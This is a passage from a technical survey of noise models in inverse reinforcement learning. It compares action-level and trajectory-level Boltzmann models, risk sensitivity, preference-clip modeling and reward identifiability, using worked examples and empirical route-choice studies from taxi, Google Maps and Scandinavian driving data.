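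Teaching material also still uses the product formula. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain that the plain exponential holds only for deterministic environments, and they give the product formula for random ones. They do not cover the causal version, although they recommend the survey by Osa and colleagues, which does. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the 2008 model with handling randomness in the environment, but the model does so only in the sense that its formula includes the transition probabilities.

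### Asking a sequence model for a high return

The same confusion of luck with good choice occurs in methods that turn reinforcement learning into prediction. A *Decision Transformer*, for example, learns from recorded trajectories to predict the next action from the current state and the return that followed. To get good behavior, the user asks for a high return and follows the predicted actions.

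*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails in a gambling task. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time, but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The recorded data contain both equally often, so among the trajectories that earned 1, two thirds took the sure action and one third took the gamble. A model that imitates those trajectories gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, however much data it has. As in RiskyPath, conditioning on a good result makes a gamble that works half the time half as likely as a sure thing, and leaves out the gamble's losses.

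Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a model using this approach can reliably reach a requested goal if and only if knowing that a trajectory reached the goal does not change the odds of the random outcomes along it. Levine's altered odds violate this condition.

Their remedy, ESPER, has three stages. First, one network sorts the recorded trajectories into groups while a second predicts the next state from the group label. Training pushes the first network toward labels that help predict the person's or program's actions but not chance events. ESPER then computes each group's average return, and finally trains a model to predict actions from that average. In the gambling task, the groups could be the actions. Asking for a return of 1 then selects only the sure action, because the gamble's group averages −2.5.

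Paster and colleagues compared this with a Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns expected values directly. The best possible score is 1 in each task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent moves | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game *2048* | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues say that common benchmarks, such as simulated walking robots and Atari games, hide the problem because they are deterministic or nearly so. Gleave and Toyer cite these same two kinds of task as successes of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

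The 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues teaches conditioning on a target return and a simpler method that keeps only the recorded trajectories with the highest returns. It doesn't warn about luck for either method, and the second would also keep the lucky gamblers. Another method in the same chapter weights each action by its *advantage*, the expected return after that action minus the expected return in that state. This avoids the problem if the estimates are accurate, because both expected returns average over chance.

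### People who really do like risk

One might defend the product formula by pointing out that people gamble. They buy lottery tickets and overtake on blind bends, and a model that cannot represent this would misread them. But the formula has no setting for how much a person likes risk. It takes the number that describes how noisily the person chooses and uses it for both purposes. Separating the two requires a second parameter, rho:

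Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/rho) × log E[exp(rho × V(s′))]

The soft value still uses beta. A positive rho describes someone who seeks risk and a negative rho someone who avoids it. As rho approaches zero, the rule becomes the ordinary average, which is the maximum causal entropy model. The product formula is the special case in which rho equals beta. Here are three drivers in the small town with the same beta of 1:

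| Rho | Value of crossing the drawbridge | Takes the main road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (product formula) | −1.28 | 70.8% |
| 0 (maximum causal entropy) | −2.00 | 57.8% |
| −1 | −3.67 | 35.8% |

Since beta is positive, the product formula cannot produce the cautious driver in the last row, though many people buy insurance that costs more than it returns on average. The formula also implies that the most consistent choosers are the most risk-seeking, because raising beta both makes errors rarer and gives more weight to lucky outcomes. There is no obvious reason why consistency should go with risk-seeking, and the link would be easy to test.

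A single rho is still a crude description. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to avoid risk when choosing among gains, seek it when choosing among losses, and give too much weight to small probabilities. The lottery player in the earlier example may be overestimating a one-in-a-million chance rather than showing a liking for variance.

The reward can represent a person's attitude to risk for a single prize, so some economists would object that rho is unnecessary. For example, someone who values 20 coins at more than 20 times the value of one coin will accept some unfavorable bets while still maximizing expected reward. This approach works less well over many steps, because the return is a sum of rewards, and a sum cannot express a wish to keep the total from varying. Modeling a traveler who would accept one small gamble a day, but not a year in which all of them could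 go wrong together, requires more than a reward for each step.

Beta and rho can in principle be estimated separately, because rho affects choices only when outcomes are random. On mornings when the bridge is fixed in place, a driver with soft values and a beta of 1 takes the main road 75.5% of the time, whatever rho is. Suppose the same driver takes it only 35.8% of the time once the bridge can open. We can then estimate a beta of 1 from the fixed-bridge mornings and use it to infer a rho of −1 from the drawbridge mornings. The product formula cannot fit both sets of mornings, because with a beta of 1 it predicts 70.8% when the bridge can open.

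## What a reward learner gets wrong when it assumes the wrong kind of noise

A learner with the wrong noise model can often still match a person's behavior exactly by adjusting the reward it infers, which turns the error in the noise model into an error in the reward. In the examples below, beta is 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Three equal routes

Two of the three equally good routes from A to B share a first turn, so a driver with action-level noise takes the separate route on 50% of trips and each of the others on 25%. Under trajectory-level noise, equally good routes are equally common, so a learner that assumes it attributes the difference to reward. It infers that the separate route's return is higher by log(2)/beta, or 0.69 units when beta is 1. If one unit is a minute, a navigation system that used this reward would recommend the separate route even when it was half a minute slower.

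A driver with trajectory-level noise takes each route a third of the time, and so takes the shared turn two-thirds of the time. An action-level learner infers that the shared turn's Q\* is 0.69 higher than the separate road's. Because the driver chooses evenly between the two routes after the shared turn, the learner rates them as equal, and both as 0.69 better than the separate route.

Both learners reproduce the observed trips perfectly, so detecting the error takes other data, such as return trips. If three separate roads leave B, the driver with action-level noise takes each a third of the time on the way back. A trajectory-level learner that gives a route the same reward in both directions cannot match the separate route's 50% share on the way out and its 33% share on the way back. With equal numbers of trips each way, its best fit is 41.7% in both directions, and the credit for the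 separate route falls to 0.36.

If n equally good routes lie behind one turn, the error is log(n)/beta, which can be larger than the real difference in reward. The table includes the expressway and the grid of side streets with 70 routes. The learner is given every other reward and estimates only the difference in return between the two options named.

| Comparison | True difference | Action-level person, trajectory-level learner | Trajectory-level person, action-level learner |
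|---|---|---|---|
| Back street against the best route in the small town | 1 worse | 0.87 worse | 1.13 worse |
| Separate route against either route with the shared turn | Equal | 0.69 better | 0.69 worse |
| Side streets (12 minutes) against expressway (10) | 2 worse | 6.25 worse | 2.25 better |
| Side streets (9 minutes) against expressway (10) | 1 better | 3.25 worse | 5.25 better |

In each of the last two rows, one learner gets the preference backwards. When the side streets are slower, a driver with trajectory-level noise still enters them on 90.5% of trips, so the action-level learner infers that the driver likes them. When the side streets are faster, a driver with action-level noise enters them on only 73.1% of trips. The trajectory-level model predicts a far higher rate for 70 good routes, so the trajectory-level learner infers that the driver dislikes the side streets.

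### Caution that the disaster cannot explain

In RiskyPath, the product formula never gives the sure route more than two-thirds of the trips, however bad the pit is. Suppose a traveler takes the sure route on 98 trips out of 100, takes the shortcut twice and falls once. This is typical of a person with action-level noise for whom falling is worth −6.8. A learner that uses the product formula cannot match this by adjusting only the pit's reward. If it can also assume that the traveler dislikes the shortcut itself, whether or not it works, a dislike of 3.2 units gives the sure route exactly 98%. The 100 choices are about 90 trillion times more likely under this explanation than under an infinitely bad pit alone.

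Once the learner includes a dislike of the path, it can infer almost nothing about the pit's value. Any value from infinitely bad to as good as the goal fits the choices equally well if the dislike is between 3.2 and 3.9. The formula's full likelihood requires the learner to fit the outcomes too. Because the traveler fell on one of two shortcut trips, the best fit then makes the pit exactly as good as the goal, and the learner infers that the traveler doesn't mind falling but dislikes the path.

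Suppose the council covers the pit, so that the shortcut always works. The traveler now values both routes at 1 and takes the shortcut half the time. A learner that has inferred a dislike of 3.2 units for the shortcut predicts that the traveler will take it only 3.9% of the time, which would make covering the pit seem not worth doing.

The opposite mismatch makes a learner underestimate how bad disasters are. A traveler who followed the product formula would take the shortcut a third of the time even with a pit worth −100, and an action-level learner would infer from this that falling is worth about −0.39. A learner using the maximum causal entropy model would infer the same value, because the two models are identical when there is only one decision. So only trajectory-level learners that use the product formula misread caution in this way.

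### Do judges become surer as clips get longer?

People often teach a learner by watching two clips of behavior and choosing the better one. The usual model of these choices, Bradley–Terry, applies the softmax rule to the returns of the two clips, so it is a trajectory-level noise model with only two options. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses this formula with rewards summed over each clip and omits beta, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

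If clip A is better by 0.1 units per step, the model predicts that judges choose it 73.1% of the time when the clips last ten steps, and 99.995% of the time when they last a hundred. Some improvement in accuracy is plausible, since a longer clip contains more evidence, but a judge who goes by a general impression of quality may be no surer after a hundred steps than after ten.

Suppose agreement stays at 73.1% regardless of clip length. From hundred-step clips alone, the learner infers a total reward gap of 1 unit, or 0.01 per step, which is a tenth of the true value. This would be harmless if every reward shrank by the same factor, but the rewards for single events may not shrink. For example, suppose a collision has a reward of -1 and each step of jerky driving has a reward of -0.1, and judges pick the better clip 73.1% of the time whether the clips differ by one collision or by a hundred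 jerky steps. The learner then infers that a collision is as bad as a hundred jerky steps, when the judges consider it as bad as ten.

Mixing clip lengths causes a different problem. With equal numbers of ten-step and hundred-step comparisons, the best-fitting gap is 0.011 per step. This predicts 75% agreement on the long clips but 53% on the short ones, where the judges reach 73%.

Real comparisons can be much longer. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses 118 human preferences between complete driving-game runs of 2,040 to 12,407 steps. At beta = 1, 90% agreement would imply an average reward gap of about 0.001 per step for the shortest runs and a sixth of that for the longest. The paper also measures how well a reward function agrees with these preferences when it scores only part of each run. Extracts of 500 steps or more gave results similar to the full runs.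 However, people always judged full runs, so the test does not show whether they would have been less certain about shorter ones.

Researchers who simulate judges often limit the effect by design. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the true reward in each task so that the average predicted agreement is 90%, because returns differ greatly between tasks. The simulated judges in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) follow the softmax formula but also make mistakes, skip questions, declare ties and give some steps more weight than others. If mistakes reverse a tenth of the answers, agreement can't exceed 90% at any length. These precautions are reasonable, but they are based on assumptions about people rather than measurements.

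*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a finding by Knox and colleagues that differences in *regret* predict human choices between short clips better than differences in summed reward. A clip's regret is the sum, over its steps, of the best available Q\* minus the Q\* of the action taken. So even when people compare whole clips, they seem to use the values that appear in the action-level model. When outcomes are certain, two complete runs from the same start differ in regret by the same amount as in return, so the distinction matters only for partial clips. Regret, like reward, is summed over steps, so this finding does not show whether people become surer of their judgments as clips get longer.

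A learner can avoid the question by measuring beta. Ghosal and colleagues ask people to give feedback according to a reward that the learner already knows, then fit beta to that feedback. They do this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and requests to stop a robot. A learner could also fit beta separately for each clip length. In the example with constant agreement, beta would be 1 for ten steps and 0.1 for a hundred. When beta can't be measured, they recommend guessing low, because even for a person who never errs, the true reward is among the best fits at any beta.

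### What either model can recover when it is right

A learner with the correct noise model still cannot determine the reward completely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes this uncertainty by listing the changes to a reward that leave behavior the same. The list has the same two entries for action-level softmax and maximum causal entropy.

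*Potential shaping* moves reward from one step to another. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ to

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the small town, with no discounting, we could add 5 units of reward for reaching the second junction and subtract 5 for leaving it. The return of every complete route would stay the same, and so would the driver's behavior.

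*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, the drawbridge in the small town is equivalent to a crossing that always gives a reward of −2. The product formula distinguishes the two, but only by assuming that the person likes risk.

Neither change affects how policies rank by expected return, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. As Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a learner that assumes either action-level softmax or causal entropy can therefore rank all policies correctly, given enough data and if the assumed model is right. A learner that assumes perfect behavior can generally identify only the best policies. So the ambiguity gives no reason to prefer one of the two noise models over the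 other.

The guarantee holds only for the setting in which the person acted. In RiskyPath, a pit worth −6.8 has the same effect on the shortcut's expected value as a dislike of 3.9 units combined with a pit as good as the goal. Even an action-level learner cannot tell these two explanations apart using only the original trips, yet they imply opposite answers about whether to cover the pit. Observing the traveler at a second shortcut with different odds would show which explanation is right.

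Discounting creates a similar problem. Suppose a learner uses γ = 0.99 and considers a reward that adds 990 units for reaching the second junction in the small town and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. These amounts cancel exactly, because 0.99 × 1,000 is 990. Without discounting, the main road becomes 10 units worse, which makes the back street the best route. A learner could therefore fit the driver perfectly and still recommend the wrong road to someone slightly more patient. Skalse and Abate show that when people don't discount exponentially, even a learner with the correct model generally cannot infer enough to identify the best policy.

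### Which mismatches are harmless

Assuming the wrong inverse temperature, beta, is the mildest error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the learner still finds the true reward, multiplied by the ratio of the true beta to the assumed one. If a driver with beta = 1 takes the better road nine times in ten, the reward gap between the roads is 2.2 units, but a learner that assumes beta = 10 infers a gap of 0.22. The same learner earlier rejected the true reward in favor of zero only because it had no other scale to choose from. The paper also proves that more demonstrations do not remove the error when the mismatch is more than a change of scale.

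*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines other mismatches and shows that, for each model, a learner is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the model is correct apart from the value of beta. An action-level learner therefore loses this guarantee when the demonstrator follows the causal-entropy model, and vice versa. With the clips, a single wrong beta is harmless, but if beta changes with clip length, no single value is right for every comparison.

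The requirements are weaker if the learner only needs to find the best policies. An action-level learner always succeeds if, in every state, the person takes the best actions more often than any others and has some chance of taking every action. A person who slips at random at a fixed rate can meet this condition, for example, because they still usually take the best road. Skalse and Abate point out that people who follow the causal entropy model can violate it. The driver who enters the slower side streets on 90.5% of trips does so.

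They found no comparably simple condition for a causal-entropy learner, and they place its robustness between that of the action-level model and a model that assumes perfect behavior. The last row of the table shows how it can fail. The driver takes the better option most of the time, which would be enough for an action-level learner, but the trajectory-level learner still picks the expressway.

Small differences in behavior can imply very different rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a distance between two rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and at most 1. Skalse and Abate prove that under any noise model in which behavior varies continuously with reward, two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible while producing arbitrarily similar behavior. For example, a driver who prefers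 the main road by 0.02 units takes it 50.5% of the time, and one who prefers the back street by 0.02 units takes the main road 49.5% of the time. In the longer paper, they acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which may be uncommon.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct cases in which a tiny mismatch ruins the inferred reward, but these require a person who deviates at exactly the actions the learner happened to record. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

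expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, and c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve as the reward changes. Roughly, the condition is that raising a reward can't first make an action less likely and then more likely. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition, but they find that many natural biases satisfy it.

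If the driver has action-level noise and the learner assumes trajectory-level noise, this divergence is 0.0016 at the first junction of the small town and 1.7, about 1,100 times as large, at the entrance to the slower side streets. So where the bound applies, it limits the learner's error tightly in the town but only loosely in the grid.

Simulations suggest that assuming the wrong kind of noise can make the inferred reward much less accurate. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person errs with learners that always assume Boltzmann noise with beta = 10. The wrong assumption hurt inference much more than the differences between the kinds of error did. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead takes a nearby reward without noticing a better one farther away, and the learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better. Fixing beta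 at a high value may explain part of the problem, since Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting beta improved the inferred reward even when the simulated person had a systematic bias. Both results concern biases such as shortsightedness, so neither shows how much accuracy a learner loses by mistaking one of the two Boltzmann models for the other.

### When the choice hardly matters

The two models make the same predictions when every option at a junction leads to the same number of equally good continuations. The soft value then adds the same amount to each option, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Their predictions are also close in short tasks, where there are few continuations.

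The error is log(n)/beta, so a higher beta reduces it, but a beta high enough to make the choice of model unimportant for short trips may be too low for long ones. A ten-by-ten grid of blocks has 184,756 shortest routes, and the credit for them is 12.1 minutes at beta = 1 and 2.4 minutes at beta = 5. For the four-by-four grid, the credit at beta = 5 is 0.85 minutes.

When the dynamics are nearly deterministic, the product formula is safe only if the rare outcomes are mild. Suppose the shortcut in RiskyPath fails one time in a hundred instead of one time in two. The successful shortcut then has 99% of the sure route's weight, so the sure route gets at most 50.3% of trips, however bad the pit is. If the penalty for falling is a million units, the shortcut is a terrible choice, yet the learner is even less able to explain a traveler who avoids it than when the shortcut failed half the time.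 With a penalty of 1 unit, the formula undervalues the risk by less than a hundredth of a unit.

The effect of the error also depends on how the reward is used. It doesn't affect traffic forecasts for the same roads, as long as the learner makes them with its own noise model. But a navigation system that uses the reward to find the best route would send the driver who prefers the nine-minute side streets onto the ten-minute expressway.

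## Evidence from the routes people drive

Road networks are good for comparing the two noise models because a map shows the driver's options and GPS records show which ones the driver took. Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on taxi drivers' routes in 2008. A team at Google repeated the comparison in 2023 on a much larger scale and got a different result.

### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks, collecting more than 100,000 miles of driving and about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and kept 7,403 for testing. The states were more than 300,000 road segments, and the actions were 900,000 deterministic transitions between them. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, which counted the miles driven on each kind of road and the turns of each type.

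Each model had to predict the test trips from their origins and destinations.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched at 90% or better | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level noise, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level noise, best route under the learned reward | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
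| Trajectory-level noise | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The trajectory-level model came first on every measure, but it led the action-level model by only 1.5 points in shared distance. Both models beat the fastest route by much more than that. Part of the gap between them comes from label bias in the predictions, which can make an inferior route the most likely one. Predicting the best route under the action-level model's learned reward avoids this bias and closes 0.44 points of the gap. The other 1.05 points come from differences in the learned rewards.

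The gap in log probability is larger. On a typical trip, the trajectory-level model gave the real route a probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the action-level model. This measure is more relevant because the purpose of a noise model is to assign a probability to each route. However, the comparison may not have been fair. Ziebart and colleagues trained the trajectory-level model on a fixed class of "reasonably good paths", and they don't say whether they used the same class to compute the reported log probabilities. If they did, the model gained probability simply because it could not assign any to bad routes. If the unrestricted model would have put 65% of its probability on routes outside the class, excluding those routes would account for the entire gap.

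The action-level model may also have been poorly fitted. Ziebart and colleagues point out that its likelihood can have several local optima, so a search may stop at a poor one. Their text and table caption are inconsistent about whether the log probabilities come from the training trips or the withheld ones. The discrepancy probably matters little, because a model with so few weights can't memorize many trips.

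They report that the improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level. If all the test trips were independent, the 2.6-point lead in closely matched trips would be about 3.2 standard errors. But only 25 people made these trips, and one person's trips tend to be alike. Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) found in Danish driving data that grouping trips by driver made standard errors 3.5 to 5.1 times as large (*Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data*). The same correction in Pittsburgh would shrink the lead to less than one standard error. That correction is probably too large, since taxi drivers go to many different places and both models were tested on the same trips.

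### Google Maps and a setting between the two models

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues introduce a method that treats a driver's next H decisions as noisy, where H is adjustable. It first finds the value of the best route from every junction with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths. It then updates these values H times, using the log-sum-exp instead of the maximum. The modeled driver follows the resulting softmax for H decisions and takes the best route from there.

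With H = 1, the softmax uses Q\*, so each observed turn has the same probability as under action-level noise. The two models are equivalent for learning because the learner applies the rule again at every junction along the recorded route, although a single simulated drive with H = 1 would contain only one noisy turn. As H grows without limit, the values approach the soft values of trajectory-level noise. With H = 0, there is no noise and the method becomes a form of maximum margin planning.

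In the earlier choice between a 10-minute expressway and a 12-minute grid with 70 routes, a driver with beta = 1 enters the grid on 11.9% of trips when H = 1, 21.3% when H = 2, 35.1% when H = 3 and 68.4% when H = 5. From H = 8 on, the driver enters it on 90.5% of trips, the same as under trajectory-level noise. With a low H, the model therefore counts only the alternatives that branch off soon.

The full road network had 200 million states, and the data contained 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Syracuse, with 360,000 validation trips. They tried four kinds of reward: a linear function of road features, a separate number for every road segment, a neural network, and the last two combined. The table gives the results for driving. A match means the highest-reward route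 was identical to the one the driver took.

| Reward | Matches: action-level | Matches: trajectory-level | Matches: best finite H | Log probability: action-level | Log probability: trajectory-level | Log probability: best finite H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% | −3.93 | −4.44 | −3.93 |
| Per segment | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% | −26.84 | −26.75 | −26.75 |
| Neural network | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% | −3.62 | −3.73 | −3.59 |
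| Network and per segment | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% | −2.97 | −2.89 | −2.88 |

With linear rewards, the kind used in Pittsburgh, the two noise models match the same number of routes, but the action-level model gives the real route about 1.7 times as much probability as the trajectory-level model does, reversing the advantage seen in Pittsburgh. Barnes and colleagues also tested trips by two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters. The action-level model has the better log probability in five of the eight comparisons across both kinds of vehicle and all four rewards.

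One possible reason for the reversal is that Google's trajectory-level model spread probability over every route, however poor, rather than over a class of reasonable ones. Barnes and colleagues describe the Pittsburgh approach as re-ranking a few candidate routes, and they rejected it for Google Maps because the driver's actual route is often not among them. Another possible reason is that the trajectory-level model was harder to train. Its loss sometimes jumped when rewards came too close to zero, where the normalizing sum becomes infinite. The action-level model and models with any finite H don't have this problem.

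The choice of reward affected matches much more than the choice of noise model. Replacing the linear reward with the combined one raised the action-level model's matches by 4.6 points, while the two noise models never differed by more than 0.8 points for the same reward. Matches are also a poor measure of noise, since the per-segment reward matched 49% of routes but gave a typical real route a probability of about 1 in 400 billion.

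Barnes and colleagues tried H = 2, 10 and 100, and H = 10 worked best. It trained 70% faster than the trajectory-level model, but the gain in accuracy was small. With the combined reward, H = 10 matched 0.23 points more driving routes than the next-best method (p = 0.051) and 0.18 points more two-wheeler routes (p = 0.122). Choosing the best of several settings also tends to exaggerate such a gain. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all the routes within some distance and use an approximation beyond it. This is plausible, since the average drive has about 100 road segments and few drivers could compare every possible route of that length. But a finite H might also do better simply because it trains more reliably.

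The trips came from people using the app's navigation. Many were presumably following its suggested route, so the data reflect Google's routing as well as the drivers' preferences and mistakes.

### Overlapping routes

In the example with three equally good routes, two of which share a first turn, Ziebart and colleagues consider it correct for each route to get a third of the trips. Transport researchers usually consider this a mistake. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, say that one would expect half the drivers to go each way at the first junction. Knies, Lorca and Melo, in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, call a split of 50, 25 and 25 percent "more sensible", and action-level noise predicts this split. The recursive logit is equivalent to trajectory-level noise, so it has the same fault of treating overlapping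 routes as unrelated.

One remedy is the link size correction. Path size logit, which starts from a list of routes, makes a similar correction and is arguably the most commonly used route-choice model, according to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022).

Mai and colleagues instead let the amount of noise vary from road to road. In their nested recursive logit, the value of arriving by road k is

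V(k) = μₖ × log Σ exp([r(a) + V(a)] / μₖ),

where the sum is over the roads a that lead onward, r(a) is the reward for taking road a, and 1/μₖ is the beta that applies after road k. If beta is 1 at the first junction and 2 after the shared turn, the credit for having two routes there is halved. The separate route then gets 41.4% of trips instead of 33.3%, and its share approaches 50% as the later beta grows. Unlike action-level noise, this model removes the credit only by making the later choice more careful.

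The researchers tested the model on 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, on a network of 7,459 road links. They also fitted each model to a random 80% of the trips, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this 40 times.

| Model | Log-likelihood, all trips | Average log probability, held-out trips |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | −6303.9 | −3.392 |
| Nested recursive logit | −6187.9 | −3.336 |
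| Recursive logit with link size | −6045.6 | −3.252 |
| Nested recursive logit with link size | −5952.0 | −3.204 |

Nesting raises the log-likelihood by 116.0, or by 93.6 if both models include link size. Chance can't explain a gain this large from three extra parameters. But nesting makes a typical held-out route only about 6% more probable, while adding link size to the plain model makes it 15% more probable. In the fitted nested model, μ falls by about 8% for each additional road out of a junction. The value of having more roads to choose from therefore grows more slowly with their number than it does in the recursive logit.

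These results are evidence against treating all routes as independent, but Mai and colleagues did not test action-level noise. Knies and colleagues came closer to testing it, using the same trips. Their model penalizes junctions with many roads out, and kappa is the strength of that penalty. For the three equal routes, kappa = 0 gives the trajectory-level split and kappa = 1 gives the action-level split. They estimated kappa at 0.20, with a standard error of 0.04. At that value, 36.5% of drivers would take the separate route, which is much closer to the trajectory-level split, although the penalty improved the average log probability by only 0.02.

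Adding link size gives a kappa of 0.62, but this estimate is doubtful. The combined model fits worse than the link-size model, with an average log probability of −4.98 compared with −4.87. Setting kappa to zero in the combined model gives the link-size model, so the combined model should fit at least as well at its true optimum. The search probably stopped too early.

Knies and colleagues also left out turn angles, which Mai and colleagues included. The plain recursive logit has an average log-likelihood per trip of −5.65 without turn angles and −3.44 with them. As in the Google study, the features in the reward affect the fit far more than how the model handles noise.

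### Overlap by length

Whether two routes share one block or nearly their whole length, trajectory-level noise gives the separate route a third of the trips and action-level noise gives it half. The perturbed utility model, which Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Substitution in the perturbed utility route choice model*, examine in detail, takes the amount of overlap into account. It doesn't assign probabilities to routes directly. Instead, the traveler chooses a *flow* for every road, which is the probability of using that road, so as to minimize

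Σ cost × flow + Σ F(flow),

where both sums run over all roads. The flow into each junction must equal the flow out of it, apart from the origin and the destination. F is a penalty that rises faster and faster as flow concentrates on one road, so it encourages the traveler to vary routes. One common choice for F is the road's length times the square of its flow.

With this penalty, if the two overlapping routes share a fraction s of their length, the separate route gets (1 + s) / (3 + s) of the trips.

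| Length in common | Trajectory-level noise | Action-level noise | Perturbed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.3% | 50% | 35.5% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 50% | 42.9% |
| 90% | 33.3% | 50% | 48.7% |

The perturbed utility figures seem the most reasonable, because drivers have little reason to treat two routes as the same when they share only one block, or as unrelated when they differ by only one block.

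In the 2026 paper, Fosgerau and colleagues fitted the model to 18,019 trips by 574 people on Denmark's national road network, which has 98,503 links. When fitted to only four fifths of the trips, the model predicted the rest about as well as when fitted to all of them. On average, 65% of the predicted flow was on the route the driver took. The model assigned some flow to an average of 81% of that route's links and none to the other 19%, which means it gave the driver zero probability of using them.

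Because of these zeros, the model cannot be compared with the Boltzmann models by log-likelihood, since a single link with no predicted flow gives the whole observed route zero probability. In simulations, maximum likelihood failed to fit the model in a quarter of attempts with 200 trips and in every attempt with 10,000. Fosgerau and colleagues fit it by a different method and do not compare its predictions with those of a recursive logit, so the Danish results show that the model is workable but not that it is better.

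### Road closures, return trips and chance

Data on ordinary trips can favor one noise model simply because the reward omits something drivers care about, so a change to the network is a better test. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review, recommends that modelers name a substitution test that would distinguish their model from one that treats options as independent. Closing a road is one such test. Suppose the small town closes the ring road, the worst of its three routes. At beta = 1, trajectory-level noise predicts that the back street's share of traffic rises from 24.5% to 26.9%. Action-level noise predicts that it stays at 26.9%, because drivers at the first junction consider only the best way onward. With a kappa of 1, the choice-aversion model predicts a fall from 39.3% to 26.9%, because the main road becomes more attractive once it leads to a simpler junction.

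Closing most of a grid would distinguish the two models much more clearly. If roadworks left only one 12-minute route through the slower side streets, the share of drivers entering them would fall from 90.5% to 11.9% under trajectory-level noise but stay the same under action-level noise. A real test would have to account for the congestion the closure causes.

Return trips, as in the example with three equal routes, provide another test. The Pittsburgh and Google scores average over trips of all lengths, so they do not show whether either model correctly predicts how route choices change as trips get longer. Researchers could test this by fitting beta separately for short and long trips.

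Both noise models also assume that, for a given destination, a driver's next turn doesn't depend on how the driver reached the junction. Newer work casts doubt on this. According to *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026), the sequence model *RoutesFormer* can make better predictions by using longer-range patterns in a trip. Drivers may be following a plan or a habit, or their earlier turns may reveal preferences that the reward leaves out.

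Route data cannot separate a driver who plans the whole trip from one who uses soft values at each junction. As used in these studies, they also provide little evidence about choices with random outcomes. A driver who chooses a road always ends up on it, and the models treat its travel time as known. Real travel times vary, but the models cannot distinguish a driver who avoids a road because it is unreliable from one who dislikes the road itself. Mistakes are also easy to undo on most roads, so even very long trips provide little evidence about tasks in which one wrong step means failure.

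## Evidence from laboratory games: choosing move by move or choosing a plan

In a laboratory game, a single move can end the task, and the experimenter decides whether people choose each move as it comes up or commit to a plan in advance. Economists have a noise model for each kind of choice.

### The centipede game

Ann and Ben alternate moves. On each move, a player can *take*, which ends the game and gives that player the larger of two sums, or *pass*, which gives the other player the next chance to take. In a four-stage version, Ann can take $0.40 at the first stage, leaving Ben $0.10. Each pass doubles both sums, so Ben can take $0.80 at the second stage, Ann $1.60 at the third and Ben $3.20 at the fourth. The other player always gets a quarter as much as the player who takes. If nobody takes, Ann gets $6.40 and Ben $1.60.

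At the last stage, Ben does better by taking $3.20 than by passing. Ann should expect this and take at the third stage, Ben should expect that and take at the second, and Ann should therefore take the 40 cents at the first. But *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes a 1992 experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in which only 7% of first movers took at once. The share who took rose to 38%, 64% and 75% at the next three stages.

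### Noise over plans and noise over moves

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player chooses among complete strategies with probability proportional to exp(beta × expected payoff). Ann's expected payoffs depend on Ben's choices and vice versa, so the equilibrium is a fixed point where each player's beliefs match the other's actual choice probabilities.

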